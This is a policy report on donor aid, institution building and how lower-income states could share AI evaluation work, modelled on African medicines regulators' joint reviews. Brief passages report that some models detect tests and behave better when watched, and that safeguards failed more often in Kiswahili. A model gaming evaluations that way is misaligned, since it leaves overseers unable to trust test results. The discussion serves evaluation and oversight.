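Donors sometimes cause the loss themselves by hiring officials away. *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, by Knack and Rahman, models a donor deciding how many government administrators to hire for its own projects. Hiring an able official helps the donor's project, but much of the harm falls on the ministry and the other donors. The model predicts that a donor funding most of a country's projects will hire fewer officials than a donor with one small project, because emptying the ministry would damage its own work. Knack and Rahman then compared countries using ratings of their bureaucracies from 1982 to 2001, and found that the ratings tended to fall where aid was divided among many donors.

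This evidence is indirect, because the ratings do not show who changed jobs. A later study, *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness* by Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa, also casts doubt on the result. It used four measures of how divided a country's aid is and found no general harm to bureaucratic quality, though harm was more likely where the administration was already weak. Officials in Vietnam, unlike those in Burkina Faso, said that dealing with many donors had taught them to negotiate. Poaching is therefore probably a bigger danger for a small ministry than for a well-staffed one.

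Aid can also draw officials away from their work while they stay on the payroll. *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats* (Terry and Nagawa, 2026) summarises Nagawa's research in Ugandan ministries, which found that officials assigned to aid projects put more effort into those projects and less into the government's core work. According to PDRI-DevLab (2026), the University of Pennsylvania research group that published the summary, 78 per cent of aid to Uganda's public sector comes as projects. Uganda's disease investigators have to work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria because American programmes pay for them, although the ministry would presumably want work on those diseases anyway.

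Retention is hard to fix when donors pay much more than the state. *The internal brain drain* (Lemay‐Hébert, Marcelin and colleagues, 2020) describes the movement of skilled Haitians from public jobs to international organisations as an equilibrium that the gap in pay helps maintain. In Afghanistan, donors considered bringing the pay of their local staff closer to government salaries, but some feared that this would create new risks for their projects (Igoe, 2016, *Should donors pay locally hired staff less to avoid government 'brain drain'?*).

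### Routine use

Regular use gives staff practice, reveals faults while they are easy to fix, and gives a finance ministry a reason to keep funding the work. Uganda's investigators deal with food poisoning and anthrax between Ebola outbreaks, and Timor-Leste used its 2009 village elections to rehearse for the national ones. By contrast, Afghan staff abandoned a complaints database between elections and could not use it when donors restored it.

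The IMF's work in the Democratic Republic of Congo had a problem similar to that of election support in Afghanistan. Congo was at times one of the largest recipients of IMF advice and training, but the amount fluctuated widely, and Kell and colleagues found very limited results. Political instability caused some of the interruptions and would have made progress difficult even with steady help.

Kenya's 2022 election is evidence that routine use is not essential. The commission had a new supplier and a system it used only every few years, but the count was more open and the equipment more reliable than in 2013. Publishing the result forms probably made up for some of the lack of practice.

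### Legal protection and political support

A law can give an agency a budget, define its powers and make it harder for a new government to close it. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority has survived a change of governing party with the help of its 2020 Act. But legal independence is only useful if politicians respect it. Afghanistan's electoral commission was formally independent when the government overruled it on biometric devices in 2018. Some agencies also manage without much legal independence. Timor-Leste ran credible elections through an office inside a ministry.

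Managers can provide some of the protection themselves. *Patchwork Leviathan* (McDonnell 2020) draws on nearly two years of fieldwork in West Africa to explain why a few state agencies work well in weak states. Its Ghanaian cases include the commercial courts and a monetary policy department at the central bank. Managers of the effective groups could choose their staff, build a culture of careful and impartial work, and shield the team from interference. McDonnell also argues that governments with few skilled officials achieve little by scattering them across the state, and do better to concentrate them in a few units.

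McDonnell chose these groups because they were successful, so studying them alone could not show what made them different. DeMattee (2021) notes in *Bureaucrats at Work*, a review of the book, that McDonnell also studied an ordinary unit within the same parent body as each successful group, which is a good answer to the problem. DeMattee also cautions that the theory may not apply to simpler jobs, because all four successful groups did work that requires technical expertise. That limit matters less for laboratories and cybersecurity agencies than for the thousands of temporary staff who run polling stations.

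Hickey and Pruce emphasize rulers more. They introduce a comparison of finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. Effective agencies tended to appear where leaders gave politically skilled managers room to work, and were harder to protect when rival factions competed for power. Foreign support was essential to these agencies but not sufficient. It also influenced which parts of the state worked, because donors backed some agencies and neglected others. Agencies within the same country can differ greatly. Hickey and Pruce quote McDonnell's calculation that corruption scores for Ghana's best and worst agencies are about as far apart as those for Belgium and Mozambique.

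### Tools that staff can inspect and replace

Staff who understand their tools can find the cause of a wrong result, and if they can switch suppliers, they can also bargain with the one they have. Timor-Leste's hand count is easy enough to understand that party agents can check it themselves. Kenya has been able to replace its election system but has struggled to inspect it, and many African laboratories can neither inspect nor replace their sequencing machines.

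Countries can do good work with imported equipment that they don't fully control. South Africa, an upper-middle-income state, identified Omicron using foreign machines and chemicals, and Ghana's electoral commission had far fewer problems with its biometric machines after it improved its training and its rules for failed scans. A good backup procedure can therefore make up for some weaknesses in a tool that staff cannot inspect.

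### Outside checks

An outside check can show that an institution only appears to work, as laboratory audits do, or catch a mistake that its own staff missed, as the joint AI tests did.

Outside checking has the best evidence of the seven conditions, because the Ghanaian study of election observers was a randomised experiment. But the study measured machine breakdowns on a single day, not whether an institution lasted. Someone with authority also has to correct the faults that checkers report. Afghanistan had foreign observers and, for a time, foreign members on its complaints body, but its presidential elections still ended in disputes.

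The type of check also matters. Ghana's cybersecurity ratings mostly covered laws, institutions and policies, and did not show whether its banks had rehearsed recovering from an attack.

### A planned handover

For decades, donors tried to hand over work by pairing a foreign expert with a local official who was supposed to learn the job and take over. Grevstad and Hauglin report that this expert-counterpart model mostly failed, especially in Africa. Experts spent their time on daily operations, and in 1994 most African countries still depended on foreigners for core government functions. The model worked better in engineering than in administration, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether a bridge is sound than whether a ministry is well run.

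Donors and recipients both had reasons not to finish the handover. Donors wanted to keep control of their money because they feared corruption, and recipients had little incentive to end a flow of aid. Evaluations found that foreigners often stayed in their posts even when local staff could have replaced them. Berg proposed that donors transfer authority over projects in steps, as recipients became better able to manage them. *Institution Building as a Development Assistance Method*, a literature review by Sweden's aid agency, Sida, also found that donors seemed worse at building institutions than at other work. It attributed this partly to the difficulty of the task, and said that people had often underestimated how political it is.

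Timor-Leste's experience between 2007 and 2012 supports a gradual handover, while Uganda has taken over much of the teaching in its fellowship but pays little of the cost.

Uganda's laboratories kept working in 2025 after a sudden cut that nobody had planned for, so a planned handover is not always necessary. Such a handover may also never end if every delay leads to another extension.

It is unclear how much support donors should provide during the transition. Many officials Kell and colleagues interviewed wanted more follow-up from the IMF. Some IMF staff worried that placing a full-time expert in a ministry would reduce the ministry's incentive to develop its own skills. The IMF had not systematically compared the cost and results of long-term experts with those of shorter visits, so neither side had good evidence.

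### Solving local problems

An institution could meet several of these conditions and still do the wrong job. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, describe an African education ministry that was about to receive its sixth large aid project. The previous five, over 20 years, were meant to build both schools and the ministry's abilities, but succeeded only with the schools. The paper argues that governments can stay in such a trap for decades because donors keep rewarding institutions that look right but do not work.

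Their alternative has four principles:

- Start with a problem that local people have identified, rather than a solution from abroad.
- Give officials permission to depart from the plan and experiment.
- Check results quickly and adjust, instead of waiting for an evaluation at the end.
- Involve the many people who will have to carry out or accept the change, not only a few experts.

The laboratory programme SLMTA works in much the same way: staff choose a fault, change a procedure and count again. Timor-Leste's officials also adapted, quietly ignoring an impractical rule on voters with Covid symptoms. Afghanistan's forgotten strategic plan is a good example of what Andrews and colleagues criticise.

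But SLMTA also uses a standard WHO checklist that its laboratories did not write. Its gains suggest that foreign standards can be useful if staff have freedom in how they meet them. Local freedom is also risky, because an election official who departs from the rules may be helping a candidate rather than solving a practical problem. Andrews and colleagues present their method as a synthesis of other people's ideas, and their paper does not test it against conventional projects.

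### How much the comparison can show

The eight cases are not a random sample, because all of them were documented. Successful programmes are easier to document because their staff have reasons to publish and donors like to pay for the report. When a laboratory closes, its staff rarely publish an account of it. Afghanistan is an exception because the United States had an agency whose job was to audit the spending there.

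The IMF's evidence on how well its help works varies by source. In Kell and colleagues' survey, 90 per cent of respondents from countries that had received substantial help agreed that it had a sustained effect. Yet the IMF's project ratings classed only 55 per cent of outcomes as largely or fully achieved. The evaluators thought these ratings might be too low, but the IMF does not rate projects again after they end. The evaluators' country studies found lasting results in some places and few or none in others.

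Political demand may explain much of the pattern in the table. A government that wants honest elections is likely to pay for them, keep good staff and accept observers, and donors may also do their best work with it. Georgia (an upper-middle-income state) and Sri Lanka both received a lot of IMF advice while they had IMF loans, and both acted on it. After the loan programmes ended, Georgia continued its reforms, but Sri Lanka reversed the ones its government had never been committed to. This suggests that similar help can have very different results depending on what the government wants.

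Explaining success by a government's commitment can become circular, because observers may conclude that a government was committed because its reforms lasted. Avoiding this requires measuring commitment before the results are known, for example by how much of its own money a government puts in. Kell and colleagues found that the IMF considered a recipient's commitment the main cause of success but had done little to measure it. They also noted that, unlike some other providers, the IMF did not require governments to approve the terms of its help or to promise to support its experts.

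Donors' priorities can differ from those of the governments they help. In the same survey, donors ranked climate change as the most important subject for IMF help, while recipients ranked it eighth and put the financial sector first. An institution set up to meet a donor's priority may struggle to get domestic funding later.

Comparing two functions within one country, such as Uganda's Ebola laboratories and its malaria survey, holds national wealth constant but not political demand, since ministers care more about some functions than others. The cases give fairly consistent support for keeping staff and using a function routinely, and weaker support for legal protection. They are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show that any of the seven conditions is necessary or to rank them all.

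### When outsiders should do the work

When an election or an outbreak cannot wait, outsiders may have to do the work themselves, as the UN did in Afghanistan in 2004. Outsiders can also provide neutrality that even skilled local staff cannot, as when Timor-Leste's prime minister asked the UN to verify the 2007 elections.

Substitution can prevent learning, as it did when advisers in Afghanistan set training aside to get an election held. A minister who sees that the vote went ahead may also feel less pressure to hire permanent staff.

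The OECD aid donors' 1991 principles advised against using foreigners to fill ordinary government jobs. Berg disagreed, because many foreigners called advisers were already doing those jobs. He thought donors should openly accept the practice on three conditions. Both sides should agree from the start to replace the foreigners in phases, the government should train their successors, and the foreigners should hold regular posts in the national administration. The last condition matters because foreigners in regular posts answer to local managers, whereas a separate project office can take over those managers' work.

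Berg's conditions help explain why substitution turned out differently across the cases. Timor-Leste hired more permanent election staff between 2007 and 2012, while advisers worked beside them. In Afghanistan, nobody carried out the plan to build the commission's skills, and Kenya had no such plan with its supplier in 2017.

The urgency argument is also weaker for elections than for outbreaks, because officials usually know roughly when the next election is due. Foreign staff may be unavoidable the first time, but if they are still doing the same jobs three elections later, the donors and the government have failed to plan. The UN still had a large electoral staff in Afghanistan 15 years after the 2004 election.

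Outbreaks are less predictable, and even a capable health ministry may need extra people for a few months. In 2025, WHO mobilised extra staff against Ebola in Uganda, but a Ugandan laboratory had identified the virus and a Ugandan official led the response. Such temporary help does not make a state dependent if its own staff can do the everyday work and direct the visitors.

Relying permanently on an outside provider can make sense when a country needs a service too rarely to justify building its own. South Sudan, which sends its samples to a regional sequencing centre, might have too few of them to keep its own specialists in practice. A country that can use only one centre would be safer with access to a second, in case the first closed or lost its funding.

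## Which AI evaluation tasks lower-income states can do, share or take from others

Burundi's medicines regulator has two inspectors to check drug factories, South Sudan's has three and Tanzania's has 92, according to *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*. Two inspectors cannot visit every foreign plant that supplies a country's pharmacies, so small regulators use the work of larger ones. Lower-income states face a similar problem with AI evaluation, and medicines regulators have spent decades working out which checks each country should do itself.

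### How medicines regulators use each other's work

Under reliance, a regulator uses another regulator's assessment but makes its own decision. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) compares six African agencies and describes three levels of review. In a verification, staff mainly confirm that a product is the one WHO or another trusted body has already assessed. In an abridged review, they examine part of the evidence on a medicine that a strict foreign regulator has approved, and consult that regulator's public report. In a full review, they examine all the data on quality, safety and efficacy. Egypt, Ghana, South Africa and Zimbabwe use all three.

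Egypt's drug rules show what a regulator needs before it can safely rely on another regulator's assessment. A company that wants to sell a biological drug already approved in Europe or the United States must provide a "sameness letter" confirming that the Egyptian product matches the foreign one. Under one route, it must also submit the foreign agency's full, unredacted assessment report and the questions the agency asked the company.

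WHO publishes lists of authorities whose decisions others can use, which included 39 agencies in August 2025 (WHO, 2025). It added medical devices only in July 2026, with an interim list of 12 regulators, according to RAPS's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*. This could matter for AI because many countries treat diagnostic software as a medical device. A regulator or buyer that uses the list remains responsible for its own decision (WHO, 2026).

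WHO also rates national regulators on four maturity levels. A country at level 1 has no formal system, and one at level 2 mostly reacts to problems. A level 3 regulator has a stable system and performs most functions well, and a level 4 regulator keeps improving in line with the best international practice. The rating covers nine functions and more than 268 detailed indicators, according to *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*. *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa* reports that nearly 84 per cent of African regulators were below level 3 in October 2025. Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3 in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026).

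These levels are harder to earn than most maturity scores because WHO's assessors check a government's claims and later return to check again. South Africa, an upper-middle-income state, first reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022. In August 2026, its regulator, SAHPRA (2026), announced that WHO had reassessed it and confirmed the rating.

A state needs some skill of its own to rely on another's findings, because an official who cannot read an assessment will hesitate to sign an approval. When a dangerous strain of mpox spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo in late 2023, American and Japanese regulators had already approved two suitable vaccines. The Congolese regulator did not grant them emergency approval until May and June 2024, which held up donated doses for half a year, according to *Aligning Licensure and Recommended Use to Expedite Vaccine Access*. Rwanda, a level 3 country, handled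 a Marburg virus vaccine more quickly.

### What joint reviews in Africa achieved

WHO set up the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF) in 2006, after a survey found that oversight of vaccine trials in Africa was weak. The forum brings together medicines regulators and ethics committees, which protect the people who take part in trials. Their busiest period was during the West African Ebola epidemic, when companies wanted to test vaccines that few people, and hardly any Africans, had received.

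*Implementation of accelerated research* describes a joint review in Arusha, Tanzania, on 3 and 4 February 2015. Officials from Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda met the company developing one of the vaccines. The company presented its trial plan and answered questions from the officials and the US Food and Drug Administration. Research sites explained how they had prepared. The regulators then made recommendations and agreed on a deadline for their decisions, and each country finished its own review at home.

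*The Role of The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF)* (Akanmori, Mukanga and colleagues, 2018) reports how long countries took to review Ebola trials. Guinea approved a large trial in two weeks with help from outside experts, early enough for the trial to finish before the outbreak ended. Joint reviews by several countries took one to three months, and in Ghana one vaccine expired before approval. Gabon, Kenya and Mali each reviewed small early trials alone in two to three weeks. Joint review wasn't always the quickest, but the trials differed too much in size and risk for a fair comparison. *Regulating clinical trials in a resource-limited setting* reports that Sierra Leone's regulator asked for AVAREF's help because its own reviews usually took 60 days.

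The gain is clearer for ordinary medicines. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 sources, reports that the median time for a joint review in East Africa fell from 553 days to 259. But a joint review only produces a recommendation, and a company still needs each country's approval to sell the medicine there.

Much of the time saved by joint drug reviews was lost at national approval. Miletic, Adam and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 drug companies for *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*. Five in six respondents said Tanzania gave its approval within the promised 90 days of a joint East African review, but none said so of Kenya. Some approvals took more than a year, and many companies concluded that it was faster to apply to each country separately. Miletic and her colleagues work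 for drug companies and their trade association, which want quick approvals, but patients also benefit little from a recommendation that national officials do not act on.

There is much less evidence about quality. Akanmori and colleagues, who worked for WHO, judged that joint reviews led to well-informed decisions on the Ebola trials. Yet only one country inspected its trial sites beforehand. The others could not, mainly because they lacked trained staff, and the training meant to fix this never took place. The forum had improved the work that experts could do together in meetings, but not the checks that had to be done on site.

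Sharing work can also build skills. In *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*, southern African regulators who review medicines together reported that their skills had improved markedly and that they could quickly approve products using each other's reports. They were judging their own work, but their account fits the way the reviews operate, since each regulator assesses some products itself and sees how colleagues assessed the rest.

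Trust limits how much states will rely on one another's evaluations. For *Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research*, Rahimzadeh, Ambe and de Vries (2023) consulted 12 members of research ethics committees and their colleagues about letting one committee's approval count in other countries. Those consulted feared that this would shut out local views, especially in trials with sponsors from rich countries and participants in poor ones. AVAREF avoids much of this problem by leaving the final decision with each country. The new African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, named expert committees in October 2026 to pool scientific advice for national regulators, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

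### Which AI test results travel between countries

A medicine's chemistry is the same in Nairobi and London, so a laboratory analysis done in one city is useful in the other. An AI model's parameters are also the same everywhere, but its behaviour depends on the language, the user, the operator's instructions and the tools it can use.

Lower-income states can mostly rely on evidence from other countries that a model can do something dangerous. If a British laboratory shows that a model can help an amateur break into a computer network, Kenya does not need to repeat the test, because an attacker can write to the model in English from anywhere and one well-documented success is enough to prove that the danger exists. The test does not show whether a particular Kenyan bank could withstand the attack, so the bank's staff or the national cybersecurity agency would have to test that.

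Evidence that a safeguard works in one setting is weak evidence that it works in another. A tester who sees a model refuse 1,000 harmful requests in English has learned only about those requests in English. The joint international tests found that agents carried out openly harmful requests more often in Kiswahili, so a Kenyan hospital could not have relied on a pass in English. A test that finds no dangerous ability calls for the same caution, because a more skilful tester might have found one.

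An evaluation result from one country may not hold in another, even when the language is the same. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) points out that a model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country where citizens cannot appeal against an automated welfare decision. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, calls these deployment risks. A foreign laboratory cannot detect them by examining only the model.

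Bias tests have a similar limit. Talita Dias interviewed 20 people who test or audit AI in Asia, Africa and Latin America for *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The brief notes that a widely used bias test covers race, religion, disability and several other categories but not caste, so an Indian ministry could not use its score to judge caste bias. Before Indian evaluators could run any experiments, they had to check the test's question templates by hand, remove or rewrite some, add new ones, translate them into seven languages and have people check the translations.

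Any kind of test result can go out of date when the model is updated. A drug company that changes its recipe normally has to tell the regulator, but an AI company may change a chatbot without telling the governments that use it. In an AI version of Egypt's sameness letter, the supplier would state which version of the model it was selling, with which instructions, filters and tools, and promise to report any change. The buyer would then know when a foreign test was out of date. The buyer could also rerun a small set of its own questions every month to catch unreported changes.

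Some recent models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better than they would with real users. A government that relies on another country's result can't tell whether this has affected it. Local testers have a slight advantage, because a question that a health worker dictated in a village looks less like a test than a standard benchmark question does. Detection affects deliberate behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, more than plain errors, since a model that can't translate the Tigrinya word for antibiotics will get it wrong whether or not it detects a test. Reports of failures from clinics are the best check on both, as they come from actual use.

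### Dividing the tasks

A state should do the evaluation tasks that depend on local knowledge or legal authority itself. Neighbouring states can share work that needs a shared language or expensive specialists. The most dangerous tests are best left to the few institutes that already have the staff and access.

| Task | Where it fits best | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which AI systems public bodies may buy, and for what | National | The supplier's test results and a statement of the version on sale |
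| Testing a system in the country's languages and settings | National | The product itself, a paid connection to the model or published parameters |
| Collecting reports of failures and ordering withdrawals | National | Records from the hospitals, banks and offices that use the system |
| Writing and updating question sets in shared languages | Regional | Native speakers and local experts, with no need for a company's consent |
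| Comparing several models and checking national units' work | Regional | Paid connections, rented chips and the units' raw answers |
| Testing for help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks | Taken from others | Early access to unreleased models, secure premises and secret test material |
| Working out whether models recognise tests | Taken from others | Access to a model's internal workings or written reasoning |

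Swahili evaluation is a good candidate for regional work because Kenya, Tanzania and their neighbours could maintain one set of questions and divide the cost. They would still need to adapt the questions to each country's clinical guidelines and vocabulary. Orembo argues that 54 countries cannot each build a sophisticated safety institute and proposes a regional one under the African Union. The record of joint medicines reviews supports that idea, but it also suggests that member states should agree beforehand on how quickly they will act on the institute's findings. Otherwise, national offices may delay acting on them, as they have with drug approvals.

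Data protection laws could make it harder for countries to share evaluation work. Dias describes how AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to use complicated and expensive encryption methods to test AI safety without moving personal data across borders. Regional centres could avoid much of this by sharing questions, scores and anonymous answers while keeping patients' records in their home countries.

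A state that uses other countries' tests still needs someone to read the reports, check which model version each one covers and decide whether the findings change anything locally. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that countries might divide evaluation by region or subject so that each becomes expert in part of it. An East African institute could exchange results from tests in Swahili for foreign findings about cyberattacks. The bargaining over virus samples suggests that it should agree on terms before handing over its results.

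### What open-weight models allow without permission

Evaluators who download an open-weight model can keep the exact version they tested, subject to its licence. They can repeat a test years later, run confidential patient records through the model without sending them abroad, or keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. They can also run tests that paid online access usually rules out, such as checking whether the safeguards survive further training on local data. That check matters because a ministry or local company that adapts a model to its own language may weaken its refusals without noticing.

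Lower-income states can afford the hardware to evaluate models of ordinary size. Dias estimates that evaluating a medium or large model with standard tools typically takes four to eight AI chips, while a very large model may require dozens of the most powerful chips. Google's cloud service charges from about US$500 a month for its weakest chips to US$64,000 for its most powerful. Free evaluation software includes Singapore's Moonshot and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

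The cost of an evaluation depends more on the size of the test than on the price of a chip. When Stanford University researchers compared 30 models across 42 scenarios, they spent US$38,001 on paid access to the closed models and about 19,500 hours of chip time on the open ones. A ministry choosing between two chatbots for one purpose does not need a comparison on that scale.

The commercial chatbots on citizens' phones often run on closed models, with instructions and filters that outsiders cannot see, so open weights do not help a government examine them. Evaluators can still put questions to these chatbots and judge the answers, as any user can. This black-box access is enough to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa, but not to explain why or to find out what the model would do without its filters. For that, a government needs the company's cooperation or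 a law that compels it. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to demand information, but few lower-income states could enforce such a demand against a company with no office or staff in the country.

### A worked example: one chatbot in two languages

Suppose a health ministry wants to offer patients a chatbot in English and Kiswahili. Its ten-person testing unit might consist of two engineers, a statistician, two clinicians, one specialist in each language, a lawyer, an officer who collects failure reports, and a manager.

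The unit's first job is to agree with the ministry on how it would respond to a bad result. The unit might define an unsafe answer as one that could delay urgent care or lead a patient to take a harmful dose. The ministry could then decide not to launch the chatbot in one language if it gives unsafe answers much more often in that language than in the other.

Next the unit has to decide how many questions to ask. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 10 per cent in Kiswahili and 5 per cent in English, a test with 50 questions in each language would probably find about five unsafe answers in one and two or three in the other, which could easily happen by chance. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number the unit needs:

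n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

n = 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the two languages were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real gap of this size about four times in five. The terms in the long bracket measure how much the results would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap the unit wants to detect.

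The unit therefore needs about 430 questions in each language, or 860 answers in total. It could expect about 43 unsafe answers in Kiswahili and 21 or 22 in English. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 10 per cent against 8 per cent, would take about 3,200 questions per language.

Those 430 questions must differ in more than wording, because 43 questions each worded ten ways would give the unit little more information than the 43 alone. The unit may need somewhat fewer if it asks the same questions in both languages, since part of the chance variation cancels out. The same bilingual doctors should judge the answers in both languages, so that a stricter judge in one language does not make the model look less safe there.

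The table gives a rough budget based on the Rwandan health study's prices of US$9.17 per judgment by a doctor and about 12 cents per judgment by an AI. It assumes that writing and checking a question costs as much as judging an answer, which is probably generous, and that two doctors judge each answer separately.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking questions | 860 × US$9.17 | US$7,900 |
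| Generating answers | 860 × less than half a cent | Under US$5 |
| Doctors' judgments | 860 × 2 × US$9.17 | US$15,800 |
| AI judge, as a cross-check | 860 × US$0.12 | US$100 |
| Total | | About US$23,800 |

If the chatbot ran on an open-weight model, the unit would also have to rent chips. Even at Google's highest monthly rate, this would cost only about US$2,100 a day, provided the unit could pay by the day. The questions can be reused, so repeating the whole test after each of three updates would bring the year's bill to about US$71,000.

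Salaries would cost more than the tests. If each post cost US$20,000 a year, an invented figure that would be too high for some countries and too low for others, ten people would cost US$200,000 a year. That is still much less than the sums Dias lists for 2025, about US$65 million for the UK's institute and US$36.5 million for Canada's, or the roughly US$2 million that India first set aside for AI safety. The same staff could also test many other systems.

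If the doctors found 43 unsafe answers among the 430 in Kiswahili, the true rate would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent. If they found none, the rate could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent, so a chatbot answering 10,000 questions a day might give 70 unsafe answers. A test of this size can rule out a chatbot that is often unsafe, but the ministry would need reports from clinics to find rarer faults.

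If the Kiswahili version did much worse, the ministry might launch the English version, limit the Kiswahili one to low-risk subjects such as clinic opening hours, and give the supplier three months to fix the rest. The contract should state that the ministry may do this.

### Seats where others make the decisions

Lower-income states have much less influence over the tests they would take from others. Few or none of them have a place in any of the three arrangements that matter most at the end of 2026.

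The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
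- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third aim would be particularly valuable to countries that cannot examine frontier models themselves, if the experts' findings reached them. But India is the only lower-income state with its own seat in the G20. The African Union also has a seat and could speak for African states without their own.

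Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to help make frontier models safe. The announcement does not specify which countries can ask for help, how much they would get or who would pay. If the institute only sends advisers to run tests, it would be substituting for local capacity. It would be more useful to let visiting evaluators from Kenya or Ghana work on the institute's tests for a year and then take the methods home.

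In September 2026, AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they made voluntary commitments to the US government. On 3 December, the White House said six of them would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. No lower-income state is a party to the accord. Foreign governments may still benefit if the auditors make models safer everywhere, but the companies are not obliged to show the audits to, for example, Malawi's health ministry.

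Orembo notes that agreements to test models before release are also voluntary, and they leave out nearly all lower-income states. Companies understandably want to limit how many people see an unreleased product, so they are unlikely to sign separate agreements with 50 governments.

Lower-income states could ask for test results instead of direct access to new AI models. Egypt's medicines rules set a precedent by letting the regulator see the full foreign report on a drug without seeing the foreign laboratory. An institute that tests a new model could confidentially share its findings on dangerous abilities with a regional body in Africa before the model goes on sale there. It could also add a few hundred questions in Swahili or Hausa to its tests, with a regional team writing the questions and judging the answers. The developer would have to agree, but no more governments would get direct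 access to the model.

Dias proposes a wider global network of governments, developers, testers and civil society groups. That could help people exchange methods, but the same few experts already take part in several such networks. Including lower-income states in the tests that existing bodies run would probably achieve more than starting another network.

### Objections to building this capacity

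Doctors and engineers are scarce in these countries, and many people would say they have more important work to do. In the worked example, two doctors would make a total of 1,720 judgments in each round of tests. At ten minutes each, that is about 36 working days, and four rounds would take more than half of one doctor's year. That is a lot of time in a country with few senior doctors. It is easier to justify for a chatbot that could advise tens of thousands of health workers than for one that books appointments. The engineers might be harder to spare, since a cybersecurity agency also needs them. A very poor state could begin with two or three people inside its medicines regulator, who would hire outside judges and test only what the government was about to buy.

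Dias raises a related political difficulty. Governments facing hunger or war understandably put them first, and some officials believe testing slows AI adoption. The worked example suggests a test costs little compared with a national health project, but the benefit of avoiding a bad purchase is hard to see, so the low cost may not persuade a finance minister.

Sensitive results could leak. A list of requests that defeat a chatbot's safeguards in Swahili would help criminals as well as evaluators, and companies may refuse to share anything with an office they think is insecure. Institutes in rich countries have the same problem, and *AI Safety Institutes* treats confidentiality as one of the main obstacles to cooperation among them. Leaving tests on weapons and cyberattacks to others removes most of the danger. For other tests, evaluators can publish how often a safeguard failed without publishing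 the requests that defeated it. AVAREF used confidentiality agreements to protect the companies whose vaccines its members reviewed, so African regulators have experience handling commercial secrets.

But a ministry that bought a bad chatbot might prefer to keep the test results secret, so a law should require it to publish at least the error rates.

A government could also abuse the power to test. It might declare criticism of the president "unsafe" and make chatbots refuse to discuss it, or use its right to inspect a system to read citizens' questions. Critics of Ghana's draft cybersecurity law raised similar fears about vague offences and wide powers. Dias recommends that countries base their tests on international human rights law. It would also help to place the unit in a health or consumer regulator rather than the security services, limit it to systems that public bodies buy, and publish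 its criteria for outside review. These measures would make it harder to present censorship as safety work, though a determined government could still order censorship without testers.

Testing rules might also provoke a foreign government. The European Union's AI law drew threats of tariffs, and Dias warns that countries dependent on aid could not withstand such pressure. Testing conditions on what a ministry buys are less likely to draw threats than a law covering every company, because a customer normally has the right to check what it is paying for. But a large donor can still press a small government over a single contract.

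Finally, a seat in an international body may be only symbolic. Kenya's place in the International Network gave its team real work on Kiswahili, but there is no public record of the team running a model in the joint tests. A lower-income state can reduce this risk by asking, before it joins, for terms such as access to the raw answers, the right to reuse the tests, a say in the scoring rules and paid time for its staff. If the other members refuse all of these, the state would do better to keep its evaluators at home, where they could, for example, test a chatbot that its own clinics are about to use.
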